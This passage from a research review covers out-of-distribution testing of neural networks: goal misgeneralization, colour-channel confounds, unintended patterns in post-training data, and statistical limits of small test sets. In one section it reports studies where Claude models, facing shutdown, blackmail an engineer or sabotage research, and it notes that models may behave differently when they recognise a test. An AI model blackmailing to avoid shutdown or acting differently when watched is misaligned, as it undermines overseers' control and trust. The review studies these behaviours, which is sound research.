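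They also tested a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will use these more often in training. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the underlying levels separated the goals. In the game with keys and chests, however, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible reward was wrong. The program also can't find levels that separate the goals if none exist, unless it can edit levels to create some.

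An average reward over all training levels can hide an agent's complete failure on the levels where the possible goals lead to different behavior, which is a reason to report reward on those levels separately.

### What the agent was heading for

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't reliably pursuing it, but not whether the agent had learned to move right, to reach the wall or to reach the place where the coin used to be, because all of these coincided in training. To separate the first two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. This is evidence against the wall being its goal.

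"Move right" can describe a goal or a habit. An agent with the goal would go left around an obstacle if that were the only way to get further right, while one with the habit would push against the obstacle. Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable the path would be if the agent were following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. The calculation quickly becomes impractical, so they did it only in a small grid, on paths they constructed themselves. It correctly classified a path to the wrong place as goal-directed and a largely random path as not goal-directed. Nobody has used this method to show that the CoinRun agent was goal-directed.

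The agent may also not have a single goal. It had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and on 950 test images they did not differ discernibly depending on whether a coin was present. When the wall was permeable, the actor moved straight past the point the critic rated highest.

If a policy is simple enough, a researcher can find its mistake by reading the policy before running the test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy, a small decision tree, fitted the one training layout without capturing the task of avoiding lava and reaching a goal square. As one could predict from the tree, the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. This is weaker evidence for a rival goal than the CoinRun result, because getting stuck is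 a loss of competence.

### Colour, shape or something else

Even a clear preference can be misinterpreted. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. When the red line didn't block its way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to look for colour rather than shape.

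Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents. They found that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, most agents still preferred the gem to the red line.

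The explanation lay in how computers store colour. A picture consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, the two methods have different consequences:

| Channel the agent uses | Red line or green line | Yellow gem or red line |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Only the green line is visible | Only the gem is visible |
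| Red | Only the red line is visible | Both are visible |

An agent that uses the green channel goes to the gem because the red line is invisible to it. The agent isn't comparing colour with shape, even though its choice looks like a preference for colour.

The choice between a red and a green line tests this explanation, because both objects have the same shape. Among 100 agents that differed only in their seed, some preferred the red line, a similar number preferred the green one, and many had no strong preference. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the agents' choices between the gem and the red line, so the channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which the table doesn't predict for either channel.

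Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Replacing one goal with a list of preferences

In a more recent experiment, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents' goals without naming them in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 12 agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave another 96. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

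For each agent, they gave every object a score s and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, and B 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that chose A over B, B over C and C over A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between objects.

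The scores also showed that training history affects the learned goal. After training on a second object, an agent was still attracted to features of the first, even when the two objects had nothing in common. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the apparent result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the experiment can't show how much its preferences would change if they retrained it.

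They then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, although order sometimes changed an agent's preferences considerably.

### When the training data are unknown

The researchers who moved the coin had generated the training levels, so they knew the coin had always been in the same place. Outside researchers can rarely be this certain about what a large language model was trained on, because the training text is vast and developers often don't disclose it. A prompt that looks strange to a researcher may closely resemble thousands of training examples, in which case the model's answer isn't extrapolation.

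A model may also recognise a test, either because its training data described the test or because the situation shows signs of being artificial. Its answers then show how it behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

One precaution is to use a model that finished pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, before the test became public. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, which studied how Anthropic's Claude models act in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him. Anthropic published this scenario after the models had finished pretraining, so the models can't have learned about it during pretraining.

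The models could still have read many similar stories. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a drama and continues it as a fictional AI would. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. A high rate of misbehaviour may therefore depend partly on how much the test reads like fiction. Researchers can examine this by presenting the same choice in more and less story-like versions.

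### Unintended patterns in post-training data

Another option is to study a model with public training data. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers usually assemble the data for it from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines how these datasets can also teach unintended patterns. Much of the work concerns Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has released the model's post-training data.

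One of its datasets teaches the model to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of the examples ask when someone invented something that they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model should reject the premise. Two candidate rules fit these examples:

- Reject the premise if it is false.
- Reject the premise if the question has the form "When did X invent Y?"

A question with a true premise, phrased like a false-premise question, can test which pattern a model has learned. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly answered that he didn't invent it.

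Murray and colleagues then retrained the model with different data. It rejected fewer true premises when they either removed the false invention questions or added true ones with correct answers. Every version rejected over 90% of the false premises, so testing only the behaviour the developers wanted would not have revealed the fault. Excluding the whole dataset that taught the model to challenge users also made it reject fewer true premises, which suggests that other kinds of examples had contributed.

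Finding the responsible data is harder when nobody knows which feature of a prompt matters. For this, the researchers built a tool called TURF. Another language model first describes every training prompt and response with short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a faulty response, TURF works as follows:

1. It identifies the phrases that describe what is wrong with the response.
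2. It finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of responses in the training data.
3. It counts which features the corresponding training prompts have in common.
4. It reports the most frequent of these that also appears in the prompt that caused the fault.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a user merely phrased a request in elaborate language. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 closest matches came from prompts with formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. These counts show only a correlation, and the retraining experiment on invention questions gives stronger evidence of a cause.

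A change of format can also alter a model's behaviour by making the task harder, and a comparison with another model can help check for this. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same change had little effect on Qwen2, which has different training data, so the new format was probably not much harder in itself.

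For models with undisclosed training data, the researchers could find faults but not trace them to their source. Their search tool, SURF, writes prompts with various combinations of features, has a language model grade the responses for a given fault, and reuses the features that produced the worst responses. It found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, called this incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

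When SURF searched for prompts that make a model wrongly contradict the user, 52% of the final prompts did so in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show how easily the search found failures, which may be far rarer in ordinary use. However, the failures didn't depend only on the prompts' exact wording. Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts from nine searches in 20 ways each and sampled 100 responses to every version. Average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, except in a search for unnecessary mathematics.

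### Training on cases that resemble the test

A test no longer measures extrapolation if developers train the model on similar cases. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across three kinds of dilemma, which involved blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

They generated thousands of dilemmas with a similar structure and trained the model on responses in which the AI did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses lowered it to about 1%.

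They also trained a model on a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. This produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about a twenty-eighth as many as in the larger set of dilemmas. The two approaches differed on a separate automated audit, which covers a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits, while the model trained to give advice did best on the audit's overall measure.

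The dilemma score fits at least two explanations. The model may have learned to behave well when it meets this particular kind of temptation, or something about ethical behaviour that applies more widely. Only the audits could help tell these apart, because their situations remained unlike the training data.

The advice dataset's success may be due partly to the high quality of its responses, not only to the distance between the training data and the test. Claude had improved the responses by rewriting them to match Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19%. A stricter comparison would apply the same rewriting to both datasets.

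Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmails in the test, but it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training data. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

### Testing what a model learns next

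All the tests so far keep the network's weights fixed and change its inputs. The inductive-bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights instead. It involves training the network a little further on a small new task, then checking what it outputs for inputs that the new examples don't cover. The inputs can all be familiar to the network, since only the outputs have to be new.

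Consider a network that has learned to predict moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, left, right" both end at position 2. The researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each position, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences and ask it to label others. They repeat this with many random assignments and measure two things:

- whether sequences that end at the same position get the same label
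- whether sequences that end at different positions tend to get different labels

A network that has learned to keep track of position should do well on both measures, while one that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. Individual answers can't be marked right or wrong, because the examples may not determine the labels of some positions.

In the best-known application, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. It may have learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the bodies' future motion depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Or it may have learned patterns that predict orbits without representing those quantities.

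They fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. Its answers were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows the law

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them close to the true law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered the correct law every time.

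However, the comparison model had an advantage. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network may have had little information about m₁ in its inputs. This, rather than a failure to learn mechanics, could explain some of its errors in predicting force. A fairer comparison would give both models only the observed positions, or have them predict the planet's acceleration, which doesn't depend on its own mass.

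The probe gave a similar result for the board game Othello, where the list of moves completely determines the board, so missing information can't explain the result. Networks trained to predict moves chose legal ones about 90% of the time or more. After fine-tuning on random labels for board positions, they often gave different labels to games that had reached the same board. The transformer pretrained on 20 million games scored no better than an untrained one. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. This suggests that the networks had learned the distinctions needed to predict moves and often ignored other differences between boards.

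The probe has an advantage for models with unknown training data, because a model can't have memorised labels that the researcher has just made up at random. But its result depends on both the original network and the fine-tuning. A network might track the board when it chooses a move and still fail to use that information for a new task after fine-tuning on a few examples. A researcher who wants to know how a deployed model will respond to unusual inputs should test it with its weights fixed. The probe is the better choice if someone plans to adapt the model to new tasks.

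## What a few out-of-distribution trials cannot show

Suppose a researcher gives one trained network three diagnostic inputs, and all three answers match the same candidate rule. How strongly the answers support that rule depends on which other rules the researcher considered, how similar the inputs were, how many networks the claim is about and how far the inputs lay from the training data. More evidence of one kind doesn't make up for too little of another.

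### Three matching answers

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. Suppose a task has two possible answers, rules A and B disagree on every diagnostic input, and networks break their rule 10% of the time. A network that follows A gives A's answer with probability 0.9, and one that follows B gives it with probability 0.1. A single answer that matches A therefore favours A by 9 to 1. If the errors are independent, three such answers favour A by

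9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1

An answer that matches B cancels one that matches A, so two answers matching A and one matching B leave a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of A. The ratio depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If networks depart from their rule 30% of the time, which is plausible on unfamiliar inputs, three answers matching A favour it by only about 13 to 1.

Even a ratio of 729 to 1 is evidence only against B. Suppose an unlisted rule, C, gives the same answers as A on these inputs. The results then also favor C over B by 729 to 1, but they don't favor A over C. If all three rules were equally probable before the test, A now has a probability of just under 50%, and more inputs of the same kind can't raise it above 50%. In the parentheses task, LAST-SYMBOL was one such unlisted rule.

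Even a much larger experiment can fail to rule out an explanation that nobody listed. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared an LSTM with a small feedforward network, which has no memory, on a task where an agent sees only part of a grid and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Over 30 seeds, the LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the feedforward network on 58.9%. The obvious explanation is that the LSTM remembers what it has seen, but the gap could also arise because an LSTM can count steps, which helps here because the reward shrinks with time and the episode ends at a fixed limit.

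On a fresh set of maps, after longer training, the LSTM scored 95.0%. A feedforward network of about the same size scored 65.1%, or 91.7% when it also received the step number. Erasing the LSTM's state at every step lowered its score to 67.0%, and adding the step number raised it again to 91.5%. A gap was expected under both explanations, so training more seeds would have confirmed the gap without showing its cause. The same problem applies to extrapolation tests, though this wasn't one. A researcher can look for rival explanations by asking what else differs between the conditions, and then design an input or control that tells the explanations apart.

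Three matching answers are also weak evidence of how consistently a network follows a rule. By the formula used earlier for unseen solutions, they are compatible at 95% confidence with a network that breaks the rule on up to 63% of such inputs. The usual standard error for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero here because all the answers agree. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

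Language models add another source of noise, because they often choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* repeated tests with 20 random seeds and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on tests of 30 and 40 questions. Asking each question several times reduces this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the questions' difficulty is evenly spread. In that example, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

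### A hundred versions of one question

It is easy to produce a hundred diagnostic sentences by writing "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" and swapping in other nouns and verbs. But a network that mishandles one of these sentences will probably mishandle many of the others. If r is the correlation between the results on any two items, n items carry the weight of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 100 items and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about five. A thousand items would also be worth about five, because n_eff can't exceed 1/r.

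The denominator is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many more students a study needs when it assigns whole classes instead of individual students to a treatment. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all the patients in a doctor's practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would add nothing. Likewise, if a network's errors affected every sentence from a template or none of them, 100 matching answers would favour rule A by 9 to 1, the same as one answer.

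Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent items, so the 9,622 questions gave about as precise an estimate as roughly 1,000 independent ones would.

Results that are nearly uniform within each template but differ between templates suggest that items from the same template are correlated. The remedy is to write more templates. If items from different templates are unrelated, 20 templates with five items each provide about as much information as 56 independent items, while one template with 100 items provides about as much as five. Similar inputs can also all miss the same difference between networks. For example, the networks W and −W agree at every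 even step, so tests at even steps alone cannot tell them apart.

### Many trials on one network

When the claim is about an architecture or training method, testing more inputs can't replace training more networks, as the speech-recognition experiment showed. A variance formula explains why. Suppose a researcher trains n networks and tests each on m trials. The variance of the average score is

Var = σ²_net / n + σ²_trial / (nm)

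where σ²_net is the variance of the networks' true scores and σ²_trial is the variance of single trials on one network. Adding trials shrinks only the second term. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, call the first a floor that only more training runs can lower.

For the small feedforward network, Reveron-Fonseca estimated σ²_net at 0.0032 and trial-level variance components that add up to about 0.150. The table applies the formula to four designs.

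| Networks | Trials per network | Total trials | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 7.4 points |
| 1 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 64 | 640 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 64 | 6,400 | 0.7 points |

Ten networks tested on 640 trials in total give a much more precise average than one network tested on 6,400. A researcher with only one network also can't tell how imprecise the average is, because the trials contain no information about how much networks differ. An error bar calculated from the 6,400 trials alone would be about 0.6 points, roughly a ninth of the real uncertainty.

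Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may have had it but didn't give enough information to tell.

The table leaves out variation in difficulty between maps, because networks tested on the same maps share it. For a claim about new maps, this variation adds a standard error of 3.8 points with 64 maps, and training more networks doesn't reduce it. A claim about new networks and new inputs therefore requires testing many networks on many inputs.

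Yes-or-no verdicts make the uncertainty worse. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each LSTM had "acquired" the task, which required two consecutive scores above a threshold. Replaying the same saved networks with new random choices changed the verdict for 8 of the 30. Detecting a 10-point difference between the architectures would take about 11 pairs of networks using the final success rate, but 93 using the verdict. Labeling networks as "follows the rule" has the same problem if many of them score close to the cut-off.

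Small samples also make it hard to show that two architectures extrapolate alike. Training two networks of each kind and finding no difference isn't evidence that there is none. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then checking whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In one of their examples, two training methods differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin was 0.01. With two runs per method, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

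### What networks do far from their training data

Far enough from the training data, a network's response may reflect its architecture more than what it has learned about the task. This is clearest for feedforward networks with ReLU neurons. As an input moves away from the data in a straight line, the output of each first-layer neuron eventually becomes either zero or a linear function of the distance. The same then happens in later layers, so the network's output also becomes linear in the distance.

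In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that a network's output becomes nearly a straight line almost immediately outside the training range. They trained networks on various curves, fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the data, and always got an R² above 0.99. They also proved that the output of a very wide two-layer network approaches a straight line at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

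A ReLU network trained on x² for inputs from −3 to 3 might continue beyond 3 with the curve's slope at that point. Its output would then be 27 at an input of 6, where the right answer is 36, and 63 at an input of 12, where the right answer is 144. More data within the range wouldn't fix this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with the same curve in which more data cut the error inside the range almost tenfold, mainly by placing the network's existing bends better. A straight-line response far from the data therefore doesn't show that a ReLU network has learned a linear rule.

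Other architectures have other defaults:

- **Tanh neurons** level off. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) gives a proof that networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons approach a constant towards the edge of the training range.
- **Layer normalisation**, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, can replace unlimited growth with a plateau. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that the average output of very wide networks stays bounded if they contain even one such layer. Their small ReLU networks continued the local trend without it and levelled off with it.
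- **The input format** can change the outcome too. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes a tanh network that learned sin(x) from x and levelled off outside the training range. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs had an error below 1% there, and the two had indistinguishable training losses.

A network's default way of extrapolating can also produce the right answer. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well if the training data cover every direction, and that tanh networks can extrapolate a tanh curve. A researcher who saw only the correct answers might conclude that the network had learned a general rule. When the default doesn't suit the task, changing the architecture may replace one wrong continuation with another. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) compares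 several kinds of network on physics problems. Each had a different bias outside the training data, and none recovered the target.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different default for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input at all. This optimal constant solution is

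f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where L is the loss and the yᵢ are the N training answers. For squared error it is the average answer, and for an ordinary classifier it is the share of each category in the training data. The pattern appeared in eight datasets, with three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

Unfamiliar inputs matched the patterns in the networks' weights less well, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mainly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network.

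The plateau and the straight line don't necessarily contradict each other, because the experiments tested different departures from the training distribution. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed what the images looked like, for example by rotating them or adding noise. Neither result directly covers an RNN tested on a longer delay, where the inputs can stay the same size while the network runs for more steps.

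On a diagnostic input, a network's default output can look like the result of following a rule. In delayed discrimination, the answers +1 and −1 are equally common, so the constant output that minimises squared error is 0. A network that outputs 0 after a delay of 40 steps may therefore have lost the signal rather than computed that the pulses are equal. A classifier trained mostly on "reject" examples could drift to rejecting everything, and a researcher would need control inputs to tell whether it was doing that or following a strict rule such as NESTED.

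Fine-tuned language models can have a more specific default. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to questions outside the model's knowledge were always B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. Its default came from the unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data, not from the data as a whole.

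The simplest precaution is to add the defaults to the list of candidate rules. Testing at graded distances can then show whether the answers follow a rule close to the training data and the default further away. Pictures have no obvious scale like the length of a delay, so Kang and colleagues measured distance by training a small classifier to tell the test set from the training set. Its score is 0.5 if it can only guess and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Once the score reaches 1, it can't rank more distant sets. For language models, they measured distance by counting how many of 12 answers the model got wrong before fine-tuning.

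Researchers can also train a control network with the same architecture on a different task. Suppose a tanh network's output levels off outside the training range, as a candidate rule predicts. If the same architecture, trained on a straight line over the same range, levels off at a similar distance, the plateau is weak evidence for the rule. For a classifier, a useful control is a copy trained with different proportions of each answer. If the copy's answers to inputs far from the training data shift towards the category that is now most common, they probably come from the network's default answer.

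### Right answers from unintended rules, and wrong answers from good ones

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to three older reasoning models, using a set of 480 puzzles called ConceptARC. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The models had to produce both the new grid and a written rule. The researchers then judged whether each rule used the intended concept, used an unintended pattern that also fitted the examples, or was wrong.

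The models received each puzzle either as text, with colours written as numbers, or as an image. The table shows their results with medium reasoning effort and access to programming tools.

| Model | Correct grids, text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
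| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People saw the puzzles as images and solved 73% of them, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. When o3 received the puzzles as text, it produced the correct grid slightly more often than people did. But for about a fifth of all the puzzles, it produced the correct grid while stating a rule other than the intended one.

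In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and each colour is represented by a number. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. The rule fit the examples and gave the right answer, but it depends on which number stands for which colour. The same puzzle with the colours renumbered would be a diagnostic input, because renumbering can change which colour Claude's rule picks but doesn't affect which colour is in the middle.

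Beger and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.2 on the related ARC-AGI puzzles, replacing the numbers that represent colours with symbols such as "&" and "@". Accuracy on the first set of puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the numbers. The symbols may also be harder for the model to process, so keeping the numbers but shuffling which colour each one represents would be a useful control.

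With images, scoring only the grids would lead to the opposite error, underestimating how often the models recognised the concept. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They had trouble reading the images, and often got even the size of the grid wrong. o3 improved from 5.6% to 29.2% when it had programming tools, which let it analyse the image with computer-vision software. Asking a model to copy the grid can serve as a control, because copying requires reading the input but no rule. Untrained position codes in a transformer can cause the same kind of failure on longer strings.

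A model could produce a grid one way and describe it another, so its stated rule doesn't prove what it computed, even though the grids agreed with the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The rules also varied between attempts. When the models repeated 48 test cases three times, their rules received the same classification all three times in only 54% to 56% of the cases that could be compared, although the overall percentages were stable. One answer to one puzzle is therefore poor evidence of a model's usual strategy. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers couldn't be classified.

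### Tests chosen after the results

A researcher who tries several sets of test inputs and reports only the clearest result can find strong support for a rule the network doesn't follow. A network that guesses at random between two answers has a 1 in 8 chance of matching rule A on three inputs. If the researcher tries five such sets, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%. The calculation for that set alone would still give 729 to 1 in favor of rule A.

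The selection can also happen during training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures. The common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets, so that a network can't succeed by guessing the usual answer. The benchmark had no separate validation set, and most researchers used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Many methods also exploited the rarity of common training answers in the test set. A baseline that ignored the picture and drew answers at random, favouring those rare in training, beat the best published methods on some types of question.

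Readers can reasonably be suspicious when a paper reports one unusual set of inputs without explaining the choice, or when a method works on one OOD benchmark but loses accuracy on familiar data. Reveron-Fonseca reduced the risk of selective reporting by setting aside 64 maps that no network had seen and opening them once, after deciding on the main analysis. Some comparisons, including the one that gave the step number to an LSTM with an erased state, came after the main result, and the paper labels them as exploratory. They are still useful, but a new experiment should confirm them.

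### One direction of extrapolation

A network that extrapolates to longer delays may not extrapolate to stronger pulses. Xu and colleagues found that, even for linear functions, ReLU networks extrapolated well when the training data covered all directions, but had much larger errors when one input had been constant during training or some inputs had taken only negative values.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested the same question in language models. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on natural language inference, the task used in the BERT experiment, then evaluated them on seven other datasets of sentence pairs. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset, scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

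Scores on different tests may rise together because a model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each OOD score from the in-distribution score at the same checkpoint, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If the predictions for two tests are 60% and 70% and the model scores 65% and 66%, the residuals are +5 and −4 percentage points. Across checkpoints, the residuals for some pairs of tests rose and fell together, while for others one rose as the other fell. The same pair could show opposite patterns in different models. The study covers only one task and used 128 or fewer training examples per run, but it gives little reason to treat success on one OOD test as a sign of success on another.

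By contrast, the earlier paper *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that image classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy generally had higher OOD accuracy too, across many architectures and kinds of shift. Both findings can be true, because Boglioni and colleagues removed the shared improvement that produces this correlation. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some kinds of image corruption and for pictures of tissue. A strong correlation can help predict a new classifier's accuracy, but it doesn't identify the rule that the classifier uses. A researcher who has tested one direction should limit the claim to that direction or test the others.

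### What a single trial can establish

A single trial can refute the claim that a network follows a rule exactly, because that claim covers every input to which the rule applies. If the network clearly breaks the rule on one of those inputs, its answer has a probability of zero under the rule, and no number of matching answers can outweigh that.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) shows how informative such a counterexample can be. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but it accepted "25.net", which has no "@". The researchers found this string with a method that builds a small finite-state machine, a system with a fixed list of states and transitions, to imitate the network. When the two disagree about a string, the method uses that string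 to improve the machine. Some of these strings turn out to be mistakes by the network.

The method found "25.net" in less than two seconds, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. In this case, a few well-chosen strings were more informative than thousands of random ones, so it would be wrong to dismiss them because the sample was small.

The argument works only if the network is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model that samples its words can depart from a rule by chance, so one odd answer refutes only the claim that it never departs from the rule. The rule must also apply to the input and predict a definite answer. If the network's output is close to the boundary between two answers, rounding error might decide the result, so the researcher should look for a clearer case.

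A counterexample also doesn't show what the network does instead, or how often it breaks the rule. The LSTM may still detect email addresses well in practice. If the claim is that a network follows a rule on at least 95% of a certain kind of input, one exception is only weak evidence against it, and the researcher needs a properly drawn sample of those inputs to test it.

### What a report should state

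A report of an extrapolation test should state:

- whether the claim is about one network, an architecture or a training method, and whether it is about exact or approximate agreement with a rule
- the training distribution, and in which directions and how far the test inputs depart from it
- the candidate rules and their predictions, including the architecture's likely defaults, and whether the researchers wrote them down before the test
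- how the researchers chose the inputs, how many templates these came from, and which other tests they tried
- how many networks they trained, which they excluded and why, and which checkpoints they tested
- each network's answers for each kind of input, including answers that match no rule
- the results on control inputs and control networks
- the uncertainty due to the choice of networks and the uncertainty due to the choice of inputs, as separate figures
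- which analyses they planned and which they added after seeing results
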